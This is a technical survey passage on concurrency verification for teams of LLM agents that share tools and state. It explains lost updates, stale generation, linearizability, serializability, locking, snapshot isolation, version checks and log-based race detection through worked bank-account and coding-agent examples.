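# Concurrency verification for teams of LLM agents that share tools and state

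## Agents, shared tools and the order in which they act

Concurrency verification means checking what happens when several processes act on the same data at the same time. Its methods were developed for multithreaded programs and databases, and researchers now apply them to teams of agents built on large language models (LLMs). These agents may edit the same code repository, update the same database or change settings on the same cluster of servers. Sometimes the order in which their actions take effect produces a wrong result, even though no single agent made a mistake. Researchers don't yet know whether the older methods can find or prevent such orders, because an agent's next action is partly random and the agent can take a long time to choose it.

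An *agent* is a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal, a definition the software developer Willison (2025) gives in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*. On each turn the model receives its *context*, the text of what the agent has seen and done so far, and produces more text. That text may include a *tool call*, a single request to read or change something outside the context, for example by opening a file, running a command or sending a payment. The model only writes the request. An ordinary program around it, which Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026) call the harness in *Tracking State Footprints*, finds the request in the model's output, checks permissions, executes the request and feeds the result back.

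*Shared state* is anything outside the agents that more than one of them can read or change, such as files and database rows. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also count an agent's mailbox, because other agents write to it when they send messages. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an experimental team mode with mailboxes and a shared task list. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a file lock stops two teammates from claiming the same task at once. The project's own files have no such protection. The same guide warns that two teammates who edit the same file will overwrite each other, and advises users to give each teammate different files.

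An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing the next action from its context. A language model's policy assigns probabilities to possible actions, so two runs from the same context can diverge. A *history* is the recorded sequence of reads, writes and tool calls, including who made each one and when. An *interleaving* is one particular order in which the steps of several agents take effect. Each agent's own steps stay in order, but steps from different agents can be mixed in any way. Two agents with ten steps each have 184,756 possible interleavings, and adding a third agent with ten steps raises the number above five trillion.

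### The gap between reading and writing

In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) models everything an agent does to shared state as a cycle of three phases. In the read phase, the agent captures some values. In the generation phase, the model generates what to write and which tools to call. In the write phase, the agent commits the result in one step. Ordinary programs follow the same cycle, but their middle phase usually takes almost no time. An append-only log records each operation, and the length of the log serves as the clock.

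A language model generates output slowly because it produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 real sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the median step, meaning one call to the model plus the tool calls it produced, generation took 4.9 seconds and the tools took 0.1 seconds. One step in a hundred needed 1.3 minutes or more of generation. Yang and colleagues call this imbalance a temporal asymmetry. While one agent reasons, the others have time to change the same file several times.

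The timing of a single step understates the gap between a read and a write, since agents often read in one step and write many steps later. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, agents needed 8.8 model calls on average to complete a user's request, and a file opened in the first call may shape an edit in the last. The median request took 38 seconds and the mean was 4.3 minutes. Slow tools also lengthen the gap. Only 4 percent of tool calls took longer than a minute, but they accounted for 85 percent of tool time, and over all requests the agents spent more time on tools than on generation. The usual assumption that agents think slowly and act instantly therefore holds for the typical call but not for total time. A long test run between a read and a write gives another agent the same chance to change the file as long reasoning does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in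 practice* (2026) reports similar figures for Claude Code. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and by January 2026 one turn in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a value stays unchanged in an agent's context after it is read, and the agent keeps reasoning from it until it reads again or receives a message about the change. Khan uses the term *stale generation* for cases where an agent commits output based on a value that another agent changed while the model was generating. In Khan's constructed example, a flight agent reads 14 June as the trip date and spends several seconds drafting the reservation. Meanwhile, another agent moves the trip to 21 June, but the flight agent still books the flight for 14 June.

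### One account, two agents

Suppose an account holds 100. Agent A must pay a bill of 60 and agent B a bill of 70, and both have instructions never to overdraw the account. Each agent first reads the balance, then makes one tool call that sends the money and stores the new balance the agent has computed.

| Step | First interleaving | Stored balance | Second interleaving | Stored balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
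| 1 | A reads 100 | 100 | A reads 100 | 100 |
| 2 | A pays 60, writes 40 | 40 | B reads 100 | 100 |
| 3 | B reads 40 | 40 | A pays 60, writes 40 | 40 |
| 4 | B declines to pay 70 | 40 | B pays 70, writes 30 | 30 |

In the first interleaving, B reads after A has written, sees that 40 will not cover 70, and declines. In the second, both agents read 100 before either writes. A computes 100 − 60 = 40 and B computes 100 − 70 = 30. B's write lands last and replaces A's 40, so the account shows 30. But 130 has left an account that held 100, so the true balance is −30. This is a *lost update*, in which one agent, working from an older reading, silently overwrites another agent's write.

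Neither agent made a mistake. Each read the balance, checked that it covered the bill, subtracted correctly and stored the result. Mraz and colleagues describe the same problem in a team of coding agents, two of which edit one file at the same time. They argue that a better model would not have prevented the loss, since each agent acted correctly in isolation. Reading the balance again just before paying would leave less time for another agent to change it, but another write could still occur between the second reading and the payment.

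The stored balance of 30 does not show the error either, because it would be the same if B had paid and A had declined. Only the history, which records both payments, shows the error.

Two agents with two steps each have six interleavings. In two of them, one agent finishes before the other starts, and the account is safe. In the other four, both reads come before both writes, and the account pays out 130. These orders are not equally likely, so the odds of failure are not necessarily four in six. Agents that start at scattered times will almost never overlap if they finish in milliseconds, but often will if each spends a minute generating.

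In a discussion titled *Are people hitting race conditions in multi-agent LangChain setups?* on the forum of LangChain, a maker of agent software, one developer described a test with five Claude Code agents working on the same repository. About 24 percent of the intended changes disappeared, including all of one agent's authentication routes, but the build still passed. The test shows that changes can be lost silently, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens, because it was a single informal test and the developer is working on a product to prevent such losses.

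### What a checker looks for

Two steps *conflict* if different agents take them on the same item and at least one of the steps is a write. A *race* is a pair of conflicting steps with no fixed order. A's write to the balance and B's read of it are a race because no lock or rule determines which comes first.

A race is a sign of possible harm. To define harm, we have to state a property the system should have, and properties come in two kinds. A *safety property* is a statement that something bad never happens, such as "the account never pays out more than it held". A single finite history can refute it, as the second interleaving does in four steps. A *liveness property* is a statement that something good eventually happens, such as "every bill eventually receives a payment or a refusal". No finite history can refute this kind of property, because the payment or refusal might still come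 at the next step.

Checkers for agent teams mostly check safety properties. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks that two agents never hold the same lock at once and that a team never reaches a deadlock, in which agents wait on one another and none can proceed. It does not check that the team will finish, or that no agent waits forever while the others continue.

A detector is *sound* if it raises no false alarms and *complete* if it misses no real problems. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a detector that never reports anything is sound and one that flags every pair of steps is complete. Roemer, Genç and Bond (2019), in *SmartTrack*, insist on soundness because each reported race, true or false, takes hours or days to investigate.

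"Sound" also has a second, nearly opposite meaning. Xie, Naik and colleagues, in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, call a tool sound if it can detect all errors of a certain class, which race-detection researchers call complete. The abstract of a 2016 talk at the programming conference SPLASH traces the split to two traditions: people who analyse running programs use the word to mean no false alarms, while people who analyse program text use it to mean no missed errors. Below, "sound" always means no false alarms.

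### Four methods and five positions

The classical methods differ in what they take in and what they give back.

- A linearizability check takes the history of calls on one object, together with a description of how the object behaves when it has one caller at a time, and returns an order in which each call could have taken effect at one instant between its start and its return, or reports that there is none.
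- A serializability check takes the history of whole tasks and returns an order in which the same tasks, run one after another, would have had the same outcome, or reports that there is none.
- Race detection takes the trace of one execution and returns, as Pavlogiannis (2019), in *Fast, Sound and Effectively Complete Dynamic Race Detection*, frames the task, the pairs of events that form a race.
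- Model checking takes a finite model of a system and a stated property, searches every state the model can reach, and returns either a step-by-step counterexample or the result that none exists within the model's bounds.

The account example shows why linearizability and serializability checks are not interchangeable. In the bad interleaving, each read returned the most recently stored balance and each write took effect at one instant, so the calls pass a linearizability check. The interleaving still fails a serializability check, because neither running A before B nor running B before A pays out 130.

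Yang and colleagues cite work on locking from 1976 and on serializability from 1979. Most of the work that applies these ideas to LLM agents dates from 2025 and 2026, and it has produced five positions on what to do about concurrency.

- Yang and colleagues, and Mraz and colleagues with them, want the software that runs the agents to detect conflicts and isolate tasks from one another, much as a database does for its transactions.
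- Khan holds that one can find the anomalies in the recorded history of operations, with detectors that carry a machine-checked proof of soundness and completeness.
- Xia and colleagues run a model checker on the team's coordination protocol before the agents start, and use each counterexample to repair the protocol.
- Lyu and colleagues let the agents run without blocking, notify an agent when another agent's action may have undermined something it read, and leave it to that agent to repair its own work.
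- Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, keep the agents apart, giving each its own copy of the code and merging the results afterwards, a practice that Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* also recommends for tasks that touch the same files.

The camps overlap. Yang and colleagues cite Geng and Neubig's separate copies as evidence for their own case, and Lyu and colleagues aim for the same serializability that a database offers. The Yang and Lyu groups disagree more sharply about how far to trust the model. Yang and colleagues argue that conflicts become almost certain as a team grows, however good the model is, and that agents who negotiate in ordinary language waste effort on them. Lyu and colleagues rely on the model's judgement, since their guarantee holds only if a notified agent correctly works out which of its premises and pending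 actions the conflicting write affects.

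## The case for atomic tools and transactions

Yang and colleagues treat an agent as a client of shared data, like a program connected to a database, except that an agent takes far longer to finish what it starts. In their main example, coding agent A reads `utils.py`, which defines a function named `f_A`, and begins writing code in `main.py` that calls it. While A is generating, coding agent B renames the function to `func_A`. A then saves `main.py`, and the import fails. Yang and colleagues classify this failure as a stale read, a problem that database researchers have studied for decades, although it looks like poor communication between the agents.

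In their model, an action that changes the shared environment is a write, and any other action is a read. Reasoning doesn't change the environment, so it conflicts with no other action and matters only for the time it takes. They note that, for concurrency control, faster inference amounts to shorter transactions.

They would not rely on the prompt to isolate agents, because instructions to watch for concurrent edits give only brittle guarantees, and agents need more skill to manage their own locks than to use a framework that manages locks for them. How strong the isolation is should depend on the task. A team editing one codebase may need serializability, while agents in a debate, each working mostly on its own arguments, can use weaker isolation.

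Yang and colleagues also tell systems researchers to "adapt, not transplant" the database methods. A database transaction takes microseconds, so waiting or retrying adds little delay. An agent may hold a lock for minutes while it reasons, or lose minutes of reasoning when the system aborts its work. They therefore ask for refusals that explain what changed, inference that can stop when something the agent has read goes stale, and a way to rewind a model to an earlier point without recomputing its whole context. Their position paper takes its evidence from other groups' systems, so the case depends on how well the methods fit agents.

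### What it means for a tool to be atomic

The smallest unit to protect is a single tool call. Herlihy and Wing's *Linearizability* (1990) gives the standard definition of atomicity for such a call. It models an execution as a history of *invocations*, in which a process calls an operation on an object, and *responses*, in which the object returns a result. An invocation without a response is *pending*. One operation *precedes* another if its response comes before the other's invocation, and two operations are concurrent if neither precedes the other. A history is *sequential* if each response immediately follows its invocation, and *legal* if every object behaves as its specification for a single caller allows.

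A history H is linearizable if one can extend it to a history H′, by appending responses to zero or more pending invocations, so that two conditions hold once the remaining pending invocations are removed from H′:

- L1: some legal sequential history S contains the same events, in the same order for each process.
- L2: if one operation precedes another in H′, it also precedes it in S.

L1 means that the results could have come from running complete calls one after another, and L2 means that the order of those calls respects real time. If A's payment has returned before B asks for the balance, B must see the payment. If the two calls overlap, either order is acceptable.

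The original L2 referred to H where it should have referred to H′. Sela, Herlihy and Petrank (2021), in *Linearizability*, corrected this and showed that the original wording let a read return 1 and finish before any process had begun to write 1, provided the later write was still pending when the history ended. Pending calls are common among agents. When an agent's payment request times out, the money may or may not have left, and the definition allows for both possibilities.

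Linearizability is *local*: a history is linearizable if and only if the part of it concerning each object is linearizable. Herlihy and Wing prove this by combining the separate orders of all the objects with the real-time order and showing that the result has no cycles, because any cycle could be shortened repeatedly until none remained. So the developers of a ticket tracker, a file store and a payment service can each test their own tool, and a team using all three still gets atomic calls.

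### Testing a tool against its own serial runs

To check linearizability, a checker must know how the object should behave with one caller, and few developers write that down. *Line-Up* (Burckhardt, Dern and colleagues) gets this specification from the code itself. The user lists some calls, and Line-Up arranges them into small tests, typically three threads with three calls each.

In the first phase, Line-Up runs a test serially in every possible order and records the results. Three threads with three calls each have 1,680 serial orders. If the same sequence of calls gives different results, the test fails immediately, because Line-Up requires deterministic behaviour. In the second phase, a model checker runs the same calls concurrently under many thread schedules. For each concurrent run, Line-Up looks for a recorded serial run that has the same results and keeps the order of any calls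 that didn't overlap. If it finds none, it reports a violation. For example, suppose two threads each increment a counter from 0, and a later read returns 1. A read that follows both increments returns 2 in every serial run, so the counter has lost an update.

Burckhardt and colleagues used Line-Up to test 13 classes with 90 methods from Microsoft's .NET library. They traced the failures to 12 causes, seven of them bugs and five intended behaviour. Line-Up is sound, meaning that each failure it reports proves the code is not linearizable under any deterministic specification. (Burckhardt and colleagues call this completeness.) A pass shows only that the tests found no violation.

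The method suits agent tools because a tool's implementation is ordinary code, and the model's randomness does not affect the test. But it requires control over the thread schedule and the ability to restart from the same state, which an outside payment service is unlikely to offer. A search tool that returns different results for identical queries would fail in the first phase.

### Atomic calls in an unsafe task

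The account in the earlier example holds 100, and the bills are 60 and 70. Suppose the agents now have two linearizable tools. `get_balance` returns the balance, and `pay(n)` subtracts n from the current balance. This prevents the lost update, because no agent writes a balance it computed earlier, but the account can still be overdrawn. Both agents can read 100, then A can pay 60 and B can pay 70, which leaves a correctly recorded balance of −30. Each call met its specification, but the rule against overdrafts was only in the agents' instructions, and they applied it between reading the balance and paying.

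Moving the check into the tool fixes this. `withdraw(n)` subtracts n if the balance is at least n, and otherwise rejects the call and changes nothing. Because the check and the subtraction happen in one call, no agent has to hold a lock while its model runs. Each agent makes only one call, so there are only two possible orders. If A goes first, the balance falls to 40 and the tool rejects B's call. If B goes first, the balance falls to 30 and the tool rejects A's call. No single call can make the balance negative, and linearizability makes any concurrent history equivalent to a sequence of such calls, so the balance stays nonnegative for any number of agents.

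Zheng, Long and colleagues tested this in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) on 16 infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job or revoking a role, in the open-source database PostgreSQL. They forced a concurrent change between the check and the write. When the software checked and then wrote unconditionally, 45.5 percent of writes were unsafe, the same share as with no check. When the condition was part of the write, none of the 3,520 scripted decisions produced an unsafe write. However, the condition has to cover the hazard. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their declared conditions didn't cover, and the conditional writes prevented none of them. A condition on one database row is also not enough when safety depends on another row.

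### Two accounts and the precedence graph

Suppose a bank lets a customer overdraw one of two accounts as long as their combined balance stays at or above zero. Accounts X and Y hold 50 each. Agent A tries to withdraw 80 from X, and agent B tries to withdraw 80 from Y. Either withdrawal alone leaves a combined balance of 20.

| Step | Action | X | Y | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads X and Y | 50 | 50 | 100 |
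| 2 | B reads X and Y | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | A writes X = −30 | −30 | 50 | 20 |
| 4 | B writes Y = −30 | −30 | −30 | −60 |

A withdrawal tool that checks only one account can't enforce this rule. A developer could write a tool that checks both, but would have to foresee every rule that spans several objects, and the tool's code would need protection from the same interleaving. The general solution is a *transaction*, which groups several reads and writes into one unit. A history of transactions is serializable if it has the same outcome as running them one after another in some order.

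A *precedence graph* gives a test for this. It has one node for each committed transaction, and an edge from T to U whenever a step of T conflicts with a later step of U. If the graph has no cycle, one can list the transactions so that every edge points forward, and that list is a valid serial order. If it has a cycle, some dependencies put T before U and others put U before T, as the PostgreSQL wiki explains. In the example, A read Y before B changed it, so there is an edge from A to B. B read X before A changed it, so there is also an edge from B to A, and no serial order satisfies both.

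The test can be too strict, because a cycle isn't always harmful. When Burckhardt and colleagues ran a checker of this kind on the .NET classes, it gave hundreds of warnings. They inspected ten, found that all were false alarms, and stopped. In one common pattern, an operation failed to update a value and tried again. The reads from the failed attempt created a cycle but didn't affect the result.

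Serializability is not local, meaning that a system can fail to be serializable even when each object in it is serializable on its own. On account X alone, the order "B, then A" explains everything that happened, and on account Y alone, "A, then B" does, but no single order explains both. Herlihy and Wing conclude that every object in a serializable system must follow a common protocol. This requirement makes whole-task guarantees much harder to provide when three different companies hold a team's files, tickets and money. Herlihy and Wing also show that once two transactions have each read what the other is about to write, one of them may have to restart, whatever method the system uses.

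### Locking and validation

In *two-phase locking*, a transaction takes a shared lock before it reads an item and an exclusive lock before it writes one. Several transactions can hold shared locks on the same item, but an exclusive lock prevents any other transaction from locking it. Once a transaction has released any lock, it takes no new ones. Each transaction therefore has a moment when it holds all its locks, and the order of those moments is the serial order.

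In the two-account case, A and B both take shared locks on X and Y. A then requests an exclusive lock on X and waits for B, while B requests one on Y and waits for A. This is a deadlock, so the database aborts one of them, say B. A writes −30 to X, commits and releases its locks. B starts again, finds a sum of 20 and declines to withdraw 80. If both had requested exclusive locks before reading, they would not have deadlocked, but B would have waited through all of A's reasoning.

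Some agent systems offer locks as tools. *AgentRoom* (2026) describes a shared workspace for coding agents in which `room_claim` assigns a file to one agent and rejects any other agent that tries to claim it. A rejected agent can turn to other work instead of waiting. If an agent claims only the files it edits, however, other agents can still change the files it has only read.

*Optimistic concurrency control* uses no locks while a transaction is working. The transaction records the version of everything it reads and keeps its writes private. At commit, the database checks whether another transaction has changed any item in that read set. If not, it publishes the writes in the same atomic step as the check. Otherwise it discards the writes, and the transaction starts again. In the example, neither agent waits, and A commits first. B's check then finds that X has changed since B read it, so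 B's first round of reasoning is wasted and B has to read and decide again.

Yang and colleagues think neither locking nor validation is better in general. Locking suits teams whose agents often need the same items, since repeated aborts would waste a lot of reasoning, while validation suits teams whose agents rarely collide.

### Snapshots and what they miss

*A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) defined a third approach, *snapshot isolation*. Each transaction reads from a fixed version of the database, taken when the transaction starts. If two concurrent transactions write to the same item, the database aborts whichever tries to commit second. Reads never block writes or cause aborts.

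Plain snapshot isolation permits the overdraft in the two-account example. Both agents read 50 and 50 from their snapshots. A writes only X and B writes only Y, so the database finds no conflicting writes and commits both, leaving a sum of −60. This anomaly is called *write skew*. The PostgreSQL wiki gives a similar example in which a customer tries to withdraw $900 from each of two $500 accounts at once.

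A developer who puts agents' shared state in a database may therefore get less protection than expected. Fekete, Liarokapis and colleagues noted in *Making Snapshot Isolation Serializable* (2005) that all the major databases shipped with defaults weaker than serializability. Some current systems offer nothing stronger than snapshot isolation. Amazon's distributed database is one of them, according to *Aurora DSQL* (2026), though its version also respects real time. Its developers advise customers to use `FOR UPDATE` to lock the rows they read, or to design tables so that any violation of a business rule forces two transactions to write the same row. For the two accounts, a shared row holding their sum would do this.

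Khan found another gap when testing snapshot isolation with agents running GPT-4o. In one workload, a triage agent read a ticket and passed its decision to another agent without writing anything. Snapshot isolation checks only writes, so it had nothing to check. In 3 of 100 sessions the triage agent passed on a decision based on a version of the ticket that its author later replaced.

*Serializable Isolation for Snapshot Databases* (Cahill, Röhm and Fekete, 2008) introduced *serializable snapshot isolation*, which prevents write skew and which PostgreSQL now uses. Transactions still run on snapshots, but the database also tracks what each one reads, without blocking other transactions. When one transaction writes a new version of something that a concurrent transaction has read, the database records an edge from the reader to the writer. If a transaction has both an incoming and an outgoing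 edge, the database aborts one of the transactions involved. In the two-account case, A and B each have both edges, so only one can commit.

Two such edges in a row don't always belong to a cycle, so the method aborts some harmless transactions. It still allows orders that two-phase locking and classic optimistic control forbid. *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (2012) points out that both of those methods rule out even a single edge, although one edge alone doesn't break serializability.

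For agents, that extra permissiveness can do damage. Suppose B renamed the function in `utils.py` without reading `main.py`. The result, including the broken import, is the same as if A had finished before B started, so the history is serializable and the database allows it. Checking A's whole read set would have stopped A's write, because `utils.py` had changed. Serializability guarantees only that the result matches some serial order, so it doesn't prevent errors that an agent would make even when running alone.

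### Version checks at write time

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces STORM, a system that applies such a read-set check to coding agents. The agents share one workspace in which every file has a version number, and STORM records the version of each file an agent reads. When the agent tries to write, STORM compares every recorded version with the current one. If they all match, it applies the write atomically and raises the file's version by one. If any differs, it rejects the write, even when the target file hasn't changed.

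Checking only the file being written would not be enough. If accounts X and Y were files, B's write to Y would pass that check, since nobody else had touched Y. STORM would reject the write because X had changed.

When STORM rejects a write, it sends the agent the current content of the target file, the changes to that file since the agent last read it, and a list of other files that are out of date. Yang and colleagues ask for this kind of explanation. STORM also briefly reserves the target file for the rejected agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work. But it protects single writes, not whole tasks. Other agents can already see an agent's earlier writes, which stay in place if STORM rejects a later one.

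Liu and colleagues tested STORM on Commit0-Lite, a benchmark of 16 Python repositories in which agents must fill in missing code. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four coding agents, an average of 82.5 percent of each repository's tests passed, compared with 63.8 percent for agents in separate copies and 66.4 percent for a single agent. With two other models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, STORM again beat separate copies but scored slightly below a single agent.

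The version check accounts for only part of the gain. STORM also tells agents to leave a short comment above each block they edit, explaining its purpose. Without those comments, the Sonnet score fell to 70.9 percent, only 7 points above separate copies. When all tests are pooled, which gives large repositories more weight, STORM passed 46.2 percent with the comments and 26.6 percent without them, compared with 24.6 percent for separate copies. On that measure, nearly all of STORM's advantage depended on the comments.

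The software around the model needs to supply the version numbers used in version checks. Zheng and colleagues compared version checks on 3,456 proposed actions from three small models. When the model supplied the version it had read, 4.9 percent of decisions led to unsafe writes. Phi-4-mini gave a different version from the one it had seen in 43.7 percent of its proposals, and sometimes the wrong number matched the new version. When the surrounding software recorded the version instead, there were no unsafe writes.

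Version checks also block actions that are still safe. In the PostgreSQL tests, the check with remembered versions blocked 80 percent of the actions that were still safe after a concurrent change, such as a routine audit note on a record. A check of the actual safety condition blocked none of them. STORM has the same problem when two agents edit different functions in one file. Lyu and colleagues object that classical methods force a wait or a retry on every conflict, whether or not it matters.

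STORM can only block writes that go through its own file editor. Coding agents also change files from the command line, with a text-replacement command or a short script. STORM detects those changes by comparing files, but only after they have taken effect. It also doesn't coordinate commands, so two agents can run automatic formatters on the same files at the same time.

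## The case for finding races in execution logs

Transactions and version checks protect only the actions that pass through them. A checker that reads logs can cover agents it doesn't control, as long as the harness records what they read and wrote. Because it runs after the agents have acted, it can detect a bad ordering but can't undo it. Khan argues for using such checkers on agent teams, drawing on the theory of database isolation and on tools that test databases from the outside. Race detectors are similar tools for multithreaded programs, but they look for a different kind of fault.

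### Which events could have affected which

The order of entries in a log is weak evidence of cause. One machine's clock may run fast, or an agent may act before news of an earlier event reaches it. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, therefore defined an order that doesn't use physical time. One event *happened before* another in any of three cases:

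- Both belong to the same process, and the first comes earlier in it.
- The first is the sending of a message, and the second is its receipt.
- A chain of such steps leads from the first to the second.

Two events are *concurrent* if neither happened before the other, which means that neither could have affected the other.

Lamport also gave each process a counter that rises between events. Every message carries the sender's count, and the receiver moves its own counter past that number. An event that happened before another always gets a lower number, but an event with a lower number didn't necessarily happen before the other. A *vector clock* removes this ambiguity by keeping a separate count, for each process, of how many of its events could have affected the current one.

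*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example in which a testing agent reports that a patch has passed, then finds a failure and sends a second report. A committing agent receives the first report and merges the patch while the second report is still on its way.

| Event | Lamport's counter | Vector clock (tester, committer) |
|---|---|---|
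| Tester reports a pass | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Tester reports a failure | 2 | (2, 0) |
| Committer receives the pass | 2 | (1, 1) |
| Committer merges | 3 | (1, 2) |

By Lamport's counter, the failure report (2) seems to come before the merge (3). With vector clocks, one event happened before another only if none of its counts is higher and at least one is lower. The failure report has the higher tester count and the merge has the higher committer count, so they are concurrent.

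Bollig added vector clocks to ZipperGen, a framework for agent workflows. Before merging, the committer can check that the latest test result it has received is a pass for the right version of the patch. A machine-checked proof shows that the committer's calculation always agrees with the formal meaning of this condition. The condition covers only what the committer could have known, so it allows the merge in the table, which adds a failing patch to the codebase. A checker with the complete log can flag that merge, but only afterwards.

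### Data races and locksets

*Eraser* (Savage, Burrows and colleagues, 1997) defines a *data race* as two concurrent threads accessing the same variable when at least one of them writes and no mechanism prevents the accesses from being simultaneous. A happens-before detector treats releasing a lock like sending a message, and the next acquisition of that lock like receiving it. It reports two conflicting accesses if no chain of such steps connects them.

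What this kind of detector finds depends on the order in which the threads happened to run. Suppose thread 1 updates a variable `y` and then briefly takes a lock, while thread 2 takes and releases the same lock and then updates `y`. If thread 1 gets the lock first, the lock connects the two updates and the detector reports nothing, even though no lock protects `y`. It would report the race only in a run where thread 2 got the lock first. (Predictive race detectors try to infer such alternative runs from a single trace.)

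Eraser, the tool that Savage and colleagues built, instead checks whether some lock consistently protects each variable. For a variable v it keeps a set C(v) of candidate locks, which at first contains every lock. Whenever a thread accesses v, Eraser removes the locks that the thread isn't holding:

C(v) := C(v) ∩ locks held by the thread

Eraser warns if C(v) becomes empty. For example, if one thread accesses v while holding only lock 1 and another while holding only lock 2, no candidate lock remains. Eraser would also catch the unprotected `y` whichever thread ran first. To reduce false alarms, it starts narrowing the set only when a second thread accesses the variable, and it doesn't report variables that threads only read from then on.

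A lockset check still gives false alarms when threads coordinate without locks. Two agents that hand a file back and forth by message never edit it at the same time, but no lock protects it. In *Hybrid Dynamic Data Race Detection*, O'Callahan and Choi combined locksets with happens-before and got fewer false alarms than with locksets alone.

### Synchronized calls in a broken sequence

Neither kind of detector would find the overdraft in the account example. Lyu and colleagues point out that agents read and change shared state only through tool calls, and that the service behind a tool usually synchronizes those calls. Suppose each call holds the account's lock while it runs, and the order is A reads, B reads, A writes, B writes. A lockset checker finds the same lock at every access, and a happens-before detector can connect each call to the next through that lock. Neither reports a data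 race, even though the account pays out 130.

The fault is in the sequence of calls. Each agent's read and write should have run as one unit, but nothing enforced this. Lu, Park and colleagues call this an *atomicity violation* in *Learning from Mistakes*. In an *order violation*, one step should always come before another, but nothing enforces the order. For example, one agent might deploy an application before another has prepared its database.

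Lu and colleagues studied 105 concurrency bugs from MySQL, Apache, Mozilla and OpenOffice. Of the 74 that weren't deadlocks, 97 percent were atomicity or order violations, and 34 percent involved more than one variable. They didn't treat data races as a bug pattern, because some data races are harmless and a program without them can still have concurrency bugs.

Their results also suggest that a checker can check small groups of events at a time. For 92 percent of the bugs, a particular order among at most four memory accesses was enough to trigger the failure. Agent teams may not follow the same pattern, since the bugs came from programs whose threads run fixed code.

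Finding an atomicity violation requires knowing which calls form a unit. In a database, each transaction marks where a unit starts and ends.

### Testing a database from outside

A *black-box* checker works only from the requests that clients send to a database and the responses they get back. It tries to build a precedence graph from these, in which a cycle means that the history isn't serializable. But the responses don't always reveal the order of the writes. If one transaction sets X to 5, another sets it to 7 and no transaction reads X afterwards, either write could have come first.

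Each unknown pair doubles the number of possible graphs, so 20 independent pairs allow more than a million. The history is serializable if at least one of these graphs has no cycle. Deciding this is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every history.

The checker in *Elle* (2020) avoids most of the difficulty by choosing what the test clients write. Each client appends unique numbers to lists, so a read also returns the order of earlier appends. Suppose one transaction reads [4, 5] and another reads [4]. The first read shows that 4 was appended before 5. The second transaction read 4 but not 5, so it must come before the transaction that appended 5. Elle adds these orderings to the graph as edges and reports any cycle as a short list of transactions that a developer can inspect.

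Elle is sound, and its developers found anomalies in every database they checked, but it can infer less when clients overwrite plain values. *Efficient Black-box Checking of Snapshot Isolation in Databases* (2023) reports that Elle's implementation skips some checks for speed and so misses some anomalies.

Another approach leaves the unknown orders open and has a solver search for orders that give a graph without cycles. *Cobra* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) does this for serializability. Clients link to a library, collectors record the requests and responses, and a verifier checks the history as it grows. The database needs no changes, and the verifier can keep up with 2,000 transactions per second.

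These checkers are less useful for most agent teams. Agents usually overwrite files instead of appending to lists, and a file store has no transactions to mark where an agent's task starts and ends. Even a correct verdict of "serializable" may not be enough, as the broken import in `main.py` showed. Khan's flight example is also serializable because the final state would be the same if the agent had booked before anyone changed the date.

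### Stale generation on a timeline

Khan avoids the inference problem by having the software around the agents record the order directly. Each operation produces one record with the agent's name, the items and values it read, the items and values it wrote, a *read time*, and a *write time*. The read time is the length of the log when the operation starts, and the write time is the operation's position in the log when it commits.

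Operation i is a stale generation if another agent has an operation j, and there is an item c, for which three conditions hold:

- i read c, and j wrote c.
- read time of i < write time of j < write time of i.
- The value that i read differs from the value that j wrote.

The smallest example has two agents and one item, which starts out empty.

| Log length | Event | Agent 2's copy of c |
|---|---|---|
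| 0 | Agent 2 reads c and starts generating | empty |
| 0 | Agent 1 starts its own operation | empty |
| 1 | Agent 1 commits c = v | empty |
| 2 | Agent 2 commits | empty |

Agent 2's operation reads at time 0 and writes at time 2, and agent 1's writes at time 1. Since 0 < 1 < 2 and "empty" differs from v, all three conditions hold.

The definition applies whatever agent 2 writes, even if it writes nothing. It therefore covers both the flight booking and the triage agent that passed on a decision about an outdated ticket without writing. It is stricter than serializability in this respect. If each agent has only one operation open at a time, every read returns the current value, and no operation is stale, then running the operations one by one in commit order would give each of them the same values it originally read. The history is therefore serializable.

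The definition can also flag harmless cases. If agent 1 changes a value and then restores it before agent 2 commits, the first change still meets all three conditions. The log alone is not enough to determine whether a flagged change would have altered the agent's decision.

Some harmful cases don't meet the conditions. An agent that overwrites an item without reading it has no stale value to compare. Khan reproduced such a loss in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, where a user's to-do list disappeared at the end of a run because a later step had replaced it with an empty value. Detection also depends on where each record starts and ends. If the harness logs a read and a later write as separate operations, the read's record closes before the other agent's change, and the detector finds nothing.

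### Why a consistent snapshot is not enough

Stale generation can occur even when every operation reads from a consistent snapshot, where each value is the latest one at its read time. Khan shows that the timeline above meets this requirement. When agent 2 read c, the item was empty, and that value went out of date only afterwards, while the model was generating.

A snapshot guarantees that the values were correct when the agent read them, but stale generation depends on what happens between the read and the commit. Khan proves, in a model where each agent runs one operation at a time, that a history is free of stale generation only if the items each operation read stayed unchanged until it committed, or were overwritten only with the same values. A runtime can ensure this by locking those items or by checking them again at commit.

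Snapshot isolation's rule against conflicting writes would stop agent 2 from writing c, but not from writing to another item, as the flight agent does.

### Missing tools, aborted steps and reordered effects

Khan defines three more anomalies over the same kind of log.

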